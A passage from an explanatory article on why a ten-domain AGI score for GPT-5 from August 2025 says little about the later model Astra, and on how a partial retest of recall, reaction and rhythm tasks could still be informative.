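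The tests may be part of the reason. A grader has to work through dozens of abilities, and someone outside the original group would need access to the private Raven's puzzles or a substitute for them. A different grader might also use other tasks and make other decisions about tools and memory, which would make it hard to tell how much of a change in the score came from the model.

The 57% score therefore describes one product from August 2025. It is still useful as a record of what GPT-5 lacked and as a comparison with GPT-4, but it doesn't measure how close AI was to the definition in late 2026. Using it against Brockman's or Huang's claims would mean judging Astra by the results of a much older model. The lack of a new score doesn't support their claims either. To count as AGI under this definition, Astra would have to match a well-educated adult in all ten domains, and its published results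 don't cover several of them, including hearing and memory over days.

A partial retest could still be informative if it gave Astra the 20-word recall task, the simple reaction tests and the rhythm tasks, which take far less work than the whole battery. If Astra clearly failed any of them, it would fall short of 100% whatever it scored elsewhere. If it passed them all, a grader would still need the rest of the battery to calculate a total.
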